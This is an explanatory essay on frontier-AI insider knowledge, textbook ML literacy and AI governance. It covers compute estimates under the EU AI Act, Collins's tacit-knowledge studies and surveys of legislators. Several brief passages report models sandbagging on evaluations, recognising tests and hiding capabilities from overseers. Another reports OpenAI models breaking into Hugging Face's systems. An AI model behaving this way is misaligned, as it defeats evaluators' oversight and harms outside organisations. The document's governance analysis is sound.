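# Insider knowledge of frontier AI and general technical literacy in AI governance

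## Textbook machine learning and knowledge of frontier development

AI governance covers the laws, standards and official checks that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A growing share of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Policymakers (legislators and their staff, ministers and officials, regulators, and the staff of government testing bodies) can learn about them in two ways. They can study machine learning through courses, books and published papers, which gives them textbook literacy. They can also work at a company that builds frontier models, which gives them frontier knowledge of how developers train, test and scale the current models and what is coming next. Few people outside these companies have much frontier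 knowledge.

Plans for governing frontier AI tend to rely on both textbook machine learning and knowledge of frontier development. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines five American proposals, including one from OpenAI and a California bill, and lists the conditions each would need to work. Four of the five need a government with enough talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards, and all five need companies to disclose information about how they develop AI.

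### How developers make and check a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make those predictions slightly better. This stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

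Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power during inference, when they work on an answer.

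Scaling laws are the reason companies were willing to pay for the bigger runs in the first place. When researchers increase parameters, data and computing power ("compute") together, the model's prediction error $L$ falls along a smooth curve, roughly

$$L(C) \approx L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from experiments. A developer can fit the curve on small runs and extrapolate to a much larger one. But the curve describes average prediction error and doesn't predict which skills will appear when. For instance, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

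Capability evaluations are tests meant to determine what a model can do, including dangerous things like helping with a cyberattack. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Companies and governments rely partly on these results when they make decisions about a release.

A company's staff use its models in-house before release, and sometimes when no release is planned. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public, and these can directly affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the incident: an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

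### What each kind of knowledge covers

Everything in the account above is textbook material. Someone who knows it can explain how training adjusts the weights, why reinforcement learning sometimes rewards the wrong thing, and why a high benchmark score may not carry over to real work. They can also read a technical paper with reasonable skepticism. This is real expertise, and the published literature behind it is good because some developers, mostly of open models, describe their methods in great detail.

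The literature has the least to offer on the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced ones, and that this knowledge is most limited for internal systems. Frontier knowledge would fill that gap. Splitting it into five parts is useful because a person can easily have one and lack the others.

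When people think of insider knowledge, most think first of training methods. The general recipe is public, but most of the specific quantities and choices aren't, including the data and its mixture, the reinforcement-learning tasks, and the shape of the company's own scaling curves. AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development. Much of what they learn from those experiments is presumably that some ideas didn't work, which they have little reason to publish.

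Developers also know the results of unreleased models, including which safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests. An official who studies only public models is studying systems the company had some time ago.

Textbooks can teach part of how to run evaluations, but results depend heavily on how the tester runs them. Red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has. Models sometimes underperform on tests (researchers call this sandbagging), and they increasingly distinguish a test from real use. So a low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tester failed to draw it out, or that the test software broke. People who have run hundreds of these tests develop a sense of which explanation is likely.

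Outsiders can learn about an AI company's spending more easily than its plans for the next models. OpenAI publicly announced $500 billion for computing infrastructure, but it is harder to find out what the company plans to train on it, by what method and how soon.

The last part of frontier knowledge is how the company makes decisions, including who can delay a release, what sort of evidence persuades them, and how firmly a written safety policy constrains the company when a competitor is about to launch. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, so the written rules are often public, but how a company applies them is much less so. There is also no established way to validate, before a model is released, its developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. This part involves hardly any machine learning, so a lawyer who sat in on the release meetings may know more about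 it than the engineer who ran the pretraining.

"Has worked at a lab" is therefore a rather coarse description, because lab alumni (people who used to work at a company that develops frontier models) will differ a lot in which of these they ever had.

### Secret, tacit or recent

Why don't outsiders know these things already? The reason varies, and the remedy varies with it.

Some of it is secret. The number of parameters in a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps to itself) fits on one line of a document. This is proprietary information: the company could write it down, very likely has, and chooses not to share it. It may want to protect trade secrets or keep the model secure, and non-disclosure can also conceal awkward facts, such as the use of unlicensed material for training. A law can get at secrets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules lists what providers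 of general-purpose models must document and hand to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request: architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption, among other things. (There is an exemption for some open-source models, though not for the ones that pose the greatest risks.)

Some knowledge of frontier development is tacit, meaning that the people who have it haven't written it down or can't fully do so. Demanding documents is much less useful for obtaining this kind of knowledge. An official could receive every log from an evaluation and still miss what an experienced evaluator would quickly notice.

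Some knowledge of frontier development is unpublished only because it is recent. The people who have it could explain it and aren't hiding it, but it may be three weeks old and the paper isn't out yet. Even the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commission to keep themselves current, came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. Outsiders can learn any particular fact by waiting, but by then there are newer ones.

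The same piece of knowledge can be recent, secret and only partly written down. Suppose a company has just found a better way to do reinforcement learning and decides not to publish it. If a description leaks, a rival may still need months to make the method work, because the description leaves out part of what the first team learned.

### A sum that a literate official can do

Textbook knowledge of machine learning only goes so far in explaining training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Its provider then has extra duties, including model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

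For an ordinary language model there is a well-known rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So

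$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

which is nearly four times the EU threshold. No insider needed. Textbook literacy even covers the main trap, which is that in many newer models each token passes through only a fraction of the network, and $N$ should then count only the parameters in use. Someone who plugs in the full number can overshoot several times over.

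The official doesn't know $N$ or $D$ for a closed model. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 70 days, would also perform about $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. But an outsider would have to guess most of these inputs. Experts are uncertain too, and Bengio and colleagues write only that OpenAI "likely" trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

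$6ND$ also leaves out some compute even when $N$ and $D$ are known. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must also count the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material that other AI models or programs produce). The pretraining token count includes neither. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to account for, since the model generates a great many attempts and other models may score them. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models whose developer publishes its compute by the EU's hardware method. Each reinforcement-learning stage used an extra 32 Nvidia B200 chips just to run the models that judged the outputs, and the developer counted them separately. An official could not have worked out that extra compute from the parameter count, the token count and a textbook. For a closed model, nobody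 outside the developer knows whether the equivalent compute is negligible or a large part of the total.

The missing figures perhaps don't matter very much for judging whether the largest models cross the threshold. The largest training runs have likely passed $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The figures matter more for a model close to the threshold, and for anyone who wants to know where a company's recent gains came from and so how much further the same method might go.

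The rules also depend on what companies report. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no jurisdiction it covers has an independent technical means of verifying the reported number. Someone has to notice when a figure looks wrong, which takes a sense of how much compute a normal run uses.

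A fair objection is that textbook knowledge is enough to see the threshold's biggest weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to compute used at inference, although developers can now use it to make a model more capable without further training. Any technically literate official can follow that criticism today, but it is less clear whether one could have made it in 2023, when the threshold was introduced. Reasoning models, which made inference compute so important, were not yet on the market, and the people best placed to expect them were probably inside the companies.

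### Who needs to know what

The remaining questions are which kind of knowledge policymakers lack, which kind lab alumni bring with them, and how fast alumni's inside knowledge goes out of date after they leave. That decay can be described by a half-life, the time it takes a piece of inside knowledge to lose half its value over what is public. There is no reason to expect the same half-life for all inside knowledge. Knowing the plan for the next model is worth little once the model is out, while knowing how a company's leaders make decisions might stay useful until the leaders change.

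The answers may also depend on which officials face the question. In *Position*, a paper on technical talent in government, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) distinguish the expertise needed to set policy priorities from the expertise needed to turn them into workable rules and enforce those rules. Legislators mostly set priorities. Their laws take years to pass and then stay in force for years more, so a sound general understanding of what drives capability is valuable to them, while a fact that may be outdated in six months is nearly useless. Textbooks cover much of that general understanding, with the caveat about 2023.

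A regulator can demand some of the secrets. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it may lack people who know what to ask for and can tell a good answer from an evasive one. A provider over the threshold may argue that its model still falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission must then accept or reject that argument, which is hard to do well without knowing what the most advanced models can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

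Model testers, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, can learn how to test frontier models without ever having worked for a developer, because their job is to run evaluations, sometimes on models that are not yet public. A good tester might know as much about drawing out a model's abilities as anyone at the company that built it, and still not know what that company plans to train next.

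## Theory: which knowledge can be written down, talked over or only practised

An experienced tester may not be able to write down how they tell a weak model from a broken test. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought all knowledge was partly like this. As he put it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example is a face: most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, and hardly anyone can explain how they do it. (Polanyi added that the police can get much of this knowledge out of a witness by offering a collection of noses and mouths to choose from. So what people can tell depends partly on how someone asks them.)

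The mild version of the idea is that some know-how happens to be unwritten. The strong version is that no set of instructions can ever be complete, because the reader has to know how to apply them, and instructions for that would need applying too. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has long studied the subject, gives algebra as an example. A teacher can explain in a week how to move terms across an equals sign, but nobody ever taught the pupil that a chalk x and a printed x are the same symbol.

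If the strong version is right, no disclosure law could give a regulator everything a company knows. A cake recipe also leaves out some of what the baker knows, yet people can still bake from it. For AI governance, the important questions are how much knowledge disclosure would leave out and whether an official would need it.

### Copying a laser

Collins looked for the loss among physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which nobody else had achieved. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories tried to copy it. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. A laser suits this kind of study because anyone can see whether it works. The project was also small enough that someone who had built the simpler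 version before could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, and in four of the twelve transfers of know-how somebody spent a longer period at the other laboratory. Even then the first attempts often failed, which meant more visits and calls. One team outside the seven built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

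Some of what the papers left out was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalled that people who had visited another laboratory knew to mount a heavy capacitor on a frame, close to the top electrode. Others worked from a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show how long the wires should be. They put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser didn't work.

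In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A team that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British team filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

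Some knowledge also failed to spread because scientists withheld it. Scientists told Collins that visitors were welcome, but many answered questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask didn't learn it. One described his policy as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratory that helped everyone was the national leader, which had little to fear from the others.

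This is a small study of a new experimental field, and Collins says he chose a case likely to show the effect. The literature also became more detailed. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American team set out to build a laser from it, though they first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. Transfer can also take far longer. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

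Much of the apparatus in AI is software, which probably makes copying easier than it is with lasers. If a developer publishes its training code, other people can run it, and there is no equivalent of putting a laser's capacitor in the wrong place. They may still not know why the developer chose the settings in it, or what to change when a run ten times larger goes wrong.

### Much of the "tacit" knowledge is only hidden

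The laser builders lacked several quite different things, which Collins later classified in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, calls this book arguably Collins's most complete statement of the idea. The book divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because of how they relate to each other. They may keep it secret, fail to realise that the other person needs it, be unaware that they know it, or find it easier to point than to describe. The length of the capacitor wire is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person can pick it up only by spending time in that group. Cycling through traffic requires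 some collective knowledge, because the rider has to know how drivers in that city treat cyclists.

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are disputable. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) cites craft knowledge that passes between laboratories only when staff move as an example of collective knowledge, but knowledge about the laser's wire and electrodes looks relational. The distinction affects what a regulator can do, because people can write relational knowledge down once they notice it or agree to share it, whereas learning collective knowledge takes a long time spent with people who have it.

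Collins didn't apply this scheme to AI companies, so placing the five parts of frontier knowledge in it takes some judgement:

| Part of frontier knowledge | Where it mostly falls | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Relational: data and settings are concealed, while some of the craft is unnoticed or hard to describe | Disclosure for the settings, work alongside the team for the craft |
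| Results of unreleased models | Relational: concealed, or too recent to be out | Disclosure, or waiting |
| Running evaluations | Relational, with a collective part in judging what a result means | Practice with experienced testers |
| Plans for the next models | Relational: concealed | Disclosure |
| How the company decides | Collective, plus some concealed facts about who has a say | Long presence in the company |

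Nothing in the table is somatic, except perhaps the skill of installing chips. Two of the five rows, and a large part of a third, are tacit only in Collins's very broad sense. For example, a plan for the next training run is probably on somebody's slides, and an outsider with no experience could learn it by reading them for ten minutes.

When someone from an AI company says that outsiders can't understand frontier development without having been there, whether they are right depends on which part they mean. They may well be right about evaluations, but an outsider only needs to be told about plans and unreleased results. Outsiders often can't tell whether knowledge is being hidden from them or is hard to explain. The people who visited the laser builders couldn't tell which it was, and sometimes their hosts didn't know either.

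### Learning a field by talking

Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person can understand work without doing it. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do. On this account, a person who spends long enough among cyclists could come to judge questions about cycling as well as they do, even though nobody learns to ride a bicycle through conversation.

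Collins was his own main example. He began studying gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s and after some years was talking physics with them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, so the 4-kilometre detectors only had to be longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light inside the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't, so Collins asked whether the new configuration could bring new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but thought it would be the tedious kind that engineers can remove.

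If a developer has tested a safeguard on a small model and expects it to hold on a much larger one, an official could again ask what else changes between the two. An official who can't train a model could still ask this, but would need enough familiarity with models to know that something else usually changes.

Collins and Evans test this sort of fluency with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. Judges read answers from a member of a group and from someone pretending to be one, and try to tell which is which. In the gravitational-wave version, Collins and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared their answers. Seven couldn't decide and two took Collins for the physicist, according to Jim Giles's 2006 report in *Nature*.

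That result is impressive, but the test had limits. The organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. There were only nine judges, and they assessed one man who had spent nearly a decade immersed in the field. The test also measures how well someone can talk about a field, whereas governments need to make decisions. Collins himself thought the decision about LIGO's noise belonged to Barish, who would have to act on it and answer for it.

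He conceded that this might change where the public has a stake. If gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines, physicists who had set aside a small doubt because it wasn't worth more research would need to raise it again, and someone who knew the field without belonging to it might press them to do so. AI regulation looks a lot like this imaginary case.

The philosophers Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy want a low bar that admits anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with the experts. Collins and Evans object that many people, such as campaigners against the MMR vaccine, wrongly believe they can do this. Collins and Evans want some evidence of long immersion among the specialists. Attending lectures and reading published papers doesn't count, because it doesn't show which papers the specialists take seriously. For example, in 1996 the physicist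 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider it was part of the literature, but the specialists ignored it.

By this standard, textbook literacy isn't interactional expertise. An official may understand reinforcement learning well and still not know which of this month's forty papers on it the people training frontier models thought worth reading.

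### Losing a skill by not using it

Inside knowledge can go out of date as the field moves on, and people can also lose it when they stop practising. The best-known argument about this second kind of loss is in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter on nuclear weapons written with Graham Spinardi. They argue that a skill, unlike a document in an archive, survives only while people use it and pass it on. If nobody designed nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent a good deal.

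MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement to know when to trust them. This is some reason to doubt that all AI know-how is easy to copy just because AI is software. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and couldn't because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

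MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that some of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress how much they would lose without tests, but that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

Their chapter also has the nearest historical parallel to lab alumni in government. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, and went home without the written records. When Britain started its own bomb programme in 1947, those who joined it could list the components and explain the principles. Their practical knowledge was patchy, because between them they hadn't worked on everything, and knowing what the finished bomb should be like didn't tell them how to make it. Britain meant to copy the American bomb, but doing so took five years, longer than the original had taken.

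The Soviet programme had no returnees, only a detailed written description from a spy, and it took four years. This isn't a fair comparison of documents and people, because the Soviet Union spent far more and British organisations were slow to release skilled staff. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that Britain would have failed without its returnees, and on the broader view that a few insiders are worth more than a good set of files. Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments even with the files, so neither country could skip the practical work.

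The argument applies only partly to AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi worry about a whole community dying out, whereas frontier AI companies are always training new people. Their simpler premise, that unpractised skills decay, does apply to someone who leaves such a company, though they state it without measuring it in individuals. An evaluator who takes a policy job and stops running tests presumably loses skill, and the tests also change. If the evaluator's advice later gets worse, it may be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

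Insiders don't need practice to retain the knowledge that something can be done. Later weapons programmes saved a great deal of effort because they knew the first one had succeeded. Someone leaving an AI company might likewise know that a method kept working at a scale nobody outside has tried. Such knowledge can be passed on in one sentence and is valuable until it becomes public.

### Can officials get by on conversation?

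There is a decent case that they can. Collins and Evans point out that managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications routinely depend on interactional expertise. Much of a regulator's work is similar, since it involves asking for the right evidence, following the answer and noticing what it leaves out.

But Collins had advantages that officials lack. He had nearly ten years, and officials often change posts long before that. The physicists also had little reason to fear him. During the laser study, one laboratory showed him equipment that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because he wasn't a competitor. Officials aren't competitors either, but some can fine the company. The people who meet officials may also be from the policy team and never have trained a model. If the laser study is any guide, they will pass on little know-how, however honest they are.

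Collins and Evans also suspect that someone who only talks about a practice will lose or start to distort its language without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. The idea is plausible for AI, where practitioners may have changed their methods since the last conversation.

Conversation may stop being enough, however well officials keep it up. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI governance already relies on interactional expertise, and that this expertise "starts to run out" as systems outgrow the people overseeing them. Forced disclosure works for a simple tool, such as software that predicts reoffending, because the only obstacle is a trade secret. But if a frontier model can recognise tests, an evaluator who has its weights and all its training logs might still not know how it will behave in use.

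The remark about expertise is an aside in Rost's discussion. The study rates six arrangements, from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, on six requirements drawn from political theory, such as legitimacy and accountability. None of the 36 ratings measures what any overseer knows. One person devised the framework and made all the ratings. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the sample can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problems, as Rost acknowledges. Without the voluntary commitments and a nuclear regime included only as an analogy, the number of poor ratings shows hardly any trend as the systems become more capable (3, 1, 3, 4).

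The argument doesn't depend on those numbers, and part of it seems right, since no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. But a model that hides what it can do may fool the engineers who trained it as well as the regulator. The engineers do have some advantages, because they can retrain the model or run new experiments on it. But those advantages come from access and equipment, which the regulator lacks and wouldn't gain by hiring one of their former colleagues.

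### Who could learn it, and for how long

Concealed facts should be the easiest part of frontier knowledge to acquire, because an official with legal powers can demand them and needs only enough background to understand the answer. Former lab employees can also pass them on in full if their contracts allow it, but the facts will be out of date once the next model arrives.

Skill at evaluations ought to spread slowly, as people practise alongside good testers, and last as long as they keep practising. Reading reports or hearing briefings won't be enough to learn it, and neither will four years of work on pretraining data.

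Knowledge of how a company makes decisions is harder to classify. An official might pick up some of it through years of dealing with the company, and former employees will have absorbed a lot of it without trying, but one boardroom dispute could make it out of date.

Alumni in government would also change roles over time. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined gravitational-wave physics as something like emissaries from their old field, relying on interactional expertise in the new one. Alumni might start out the same way, able to do the company's work and still learning to talk to civil servants. Once they stop doing that work, they are left with the ability to discuss it, which depends on staying in touch with people who still do it. Their reputation may outlast both abilities. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, eminent scientists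 with outdated expertise who contributed to South Africa's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women.

The theory doesn't predict how many months it takes to acquire each kind of knowledge, so someone has to measure that. The laser builders never succeeded from published papers alone, so the theory would be weakened if teams with no insiders regularly reproduced the newest frontier methods that way.

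## Surveys and briefings: what policymakers know and lack

Policymakers may lack basic concepts, such as that a language model's behaviour comes from training and isn't written line by line. They may also have an outdated picture of what current models can do. This gap is separate, because someone who learned the concepts in 2023 may explain them well and still think of AI as a chatbot that invents references. Like nearly everyone outside the companies, policymakers also lack insider knowledge of frontier AI.

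Textbooks can teach policymakers the concepts they lack, but not what current AI models can do. Keeping up with new capabilities takes no inside access, only a few hours with the newest models every couple of months, but few people in politics have the time.

The evidence on all three is thin, partly because officials are hard to reach. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of how American states approach AI regulation, therefore uses committee reports instead of interviews, and concedes that policymakers' personal views "remain unknown".

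### Briefing parliamentarians

The most detailed account of what legislators know comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of its policy advisers briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Mostly they had used a chatbot now and then for simple tasks, such as help with a speech.

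Parliamentarians' staff knew slightly more about AI than the parliamentarians did, but hardly any of them could spend long on it. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Most of the staff said they wanted to learn about AI.

Many people judged the technology by their own brief use of it. One staffer said that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and García Martínez found such views relatively common. A course on neural networks wouldn't correct them. Others lacked concepts and assumed, for instance, that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

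One parliamentarian was sure that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. This is a belief about how AI companies make decisions, which is part of frontier knowledge. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always work perfectly. That question is reasonable, but it applies to any company, and presumably neither person in the room knew how an AI company's board behaves when a release is due. The briefings couldn't have supplied that knowledge, because they drew on public material, such as an open statement by scientists and chief executives and a published paper on scheming.

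These are a campaign group's impressions of people who agreed to meet it. García Martínez doesn't describe any questionnaire, so "somewhat familiar" is the judgment of an adviser with a background in economics during a 45-minute conversation. ControlAI also has a reason to notice ignorance among lawmakers, because its case for briefing them depends on it. It is harder to guess how the results were affected by who agreed to meet. The campaign first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which would make the sample better informed than Parliament as a whole. But members who already followed the subject closely may have seen no point in an introductory briefing.

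The follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), covers 140 first briefings up to February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person. It gives no new estimate of familiarity, so the doubled sample doesn't strengthen the earlier figure of 80–85%. The main changes were political. ControlAI struggled to win its first ten or so supporters, but once it had 40 or 50, members began introducing their colleagues, and by February more than 100 had backed its statement on extinction risk. MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence during debates in December, and the Lords debated an international moratorium in January. García Martínez also found that a member's personal background, such as training in computer science or a child who works in tech, affected a meeting more than their party did.

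Signatures don't measure understanding either. One in three of the lawmakers in the first account backed the campaign, but a lawmaker who understands language models well might refuse to sign because they think the extinction risk is exaggerated, and another might sign because a trusted colleague did. The totals of 100 supporters and 126 briefings also don't give a success rate, since not all the supporters came through briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes five to ten of them to constituents' emails alone. A lack of knowledge isn't always the obstacle, however. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

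García Martínez also passes on American anecdotes from an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and in April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver is another campaigner, and people tend to retell the most striking cases. Still, these gaps are elementary, and the one found in at least five offices concerns employment law, which no machine-learning course would have covered.

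### What the surveys ask

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network, and Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* described this as 23% who "understand the full implications of the technology", but the survey measured MPs' own sense of their understanding, which may be too high or too low. Sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, and the 2024 election has since replaced about half of the House.

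Only 6% of the same MPs thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to handle AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Most of them said they didn't understand AI's implications themselves, so their opinion is poor evidence of what regulators know.

In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work*, 17% of the public said they could explain AI in detail and 63% said they could do so in part. Comparing these figures with the survey of MPs can't show that MPs know less than the public, because explaining a term is much easier than understanding what a technology will do to society.

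The equivalent American survey has a bigger sampling problem. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, fewer than 2%. Those who replied probably cared more about AI than those who didn't. The closest question to a test of knowledge asked how much they had heard about AI, on a scale from "nothing at all" to "a lot". Most other questions asked for opinions. Among respondents, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release and illustrated AI with spam filters and skin-cancer diagnosis, so a legislator could truthfully answer "a lot" while knowing nothing about language models.

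Since then, surveys have mostly asked about use:

- A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024, as The Economist (2026) reports.
- Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 used it in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Even so, 38% were undecided on whether government should use it more.
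- For civil servants, the magazine Governing cites a 2024 survey by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, in which 51% of American federal, state and local government employees used an AI application at least several times a week.

Regular use presumably corrects some opinions formed by asking a chatbot for a chicken recipe, but it is a weak guide to what else AI can do. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails gets little hint that the same company's models could break into another firm's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

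One reason surveys ask only about familiarity, confidence and use is that knowledge of current AI is hard to test. A test of basic concepts would be easy to write, and its answers would stay correct for years. A test of current capabilities might list ten tasks and ask which of them the best public model can complete, but its answer key would need replacing every few months. *Keeping Pace*, a POPVOX Foundation newsletter for congressional staff, counts three product announcements by Anthropic in ten days of April 2026 and two releases by OpenAI the week after. An outsider couldn't mark a test of frontier knowledge at all, because only people inside the companies know the answers. So most surveys measure at most the gap in basic concepts, and they do so by asking people to rate themselves.

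### Sending legislators information

An experiment can avoid relying on self-ratings by measuring what people do. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe one that covered all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to send each legislator a randomly assigned version of an email. Some versions contained expert information with fact sheets. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar.

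The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports in its abstract that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% compared with the control group, and it treats the two as equally effective. Engagement was higher in states with little experience of AI policy. It was also higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, so the offices that probably needed help most were less likely to use it.

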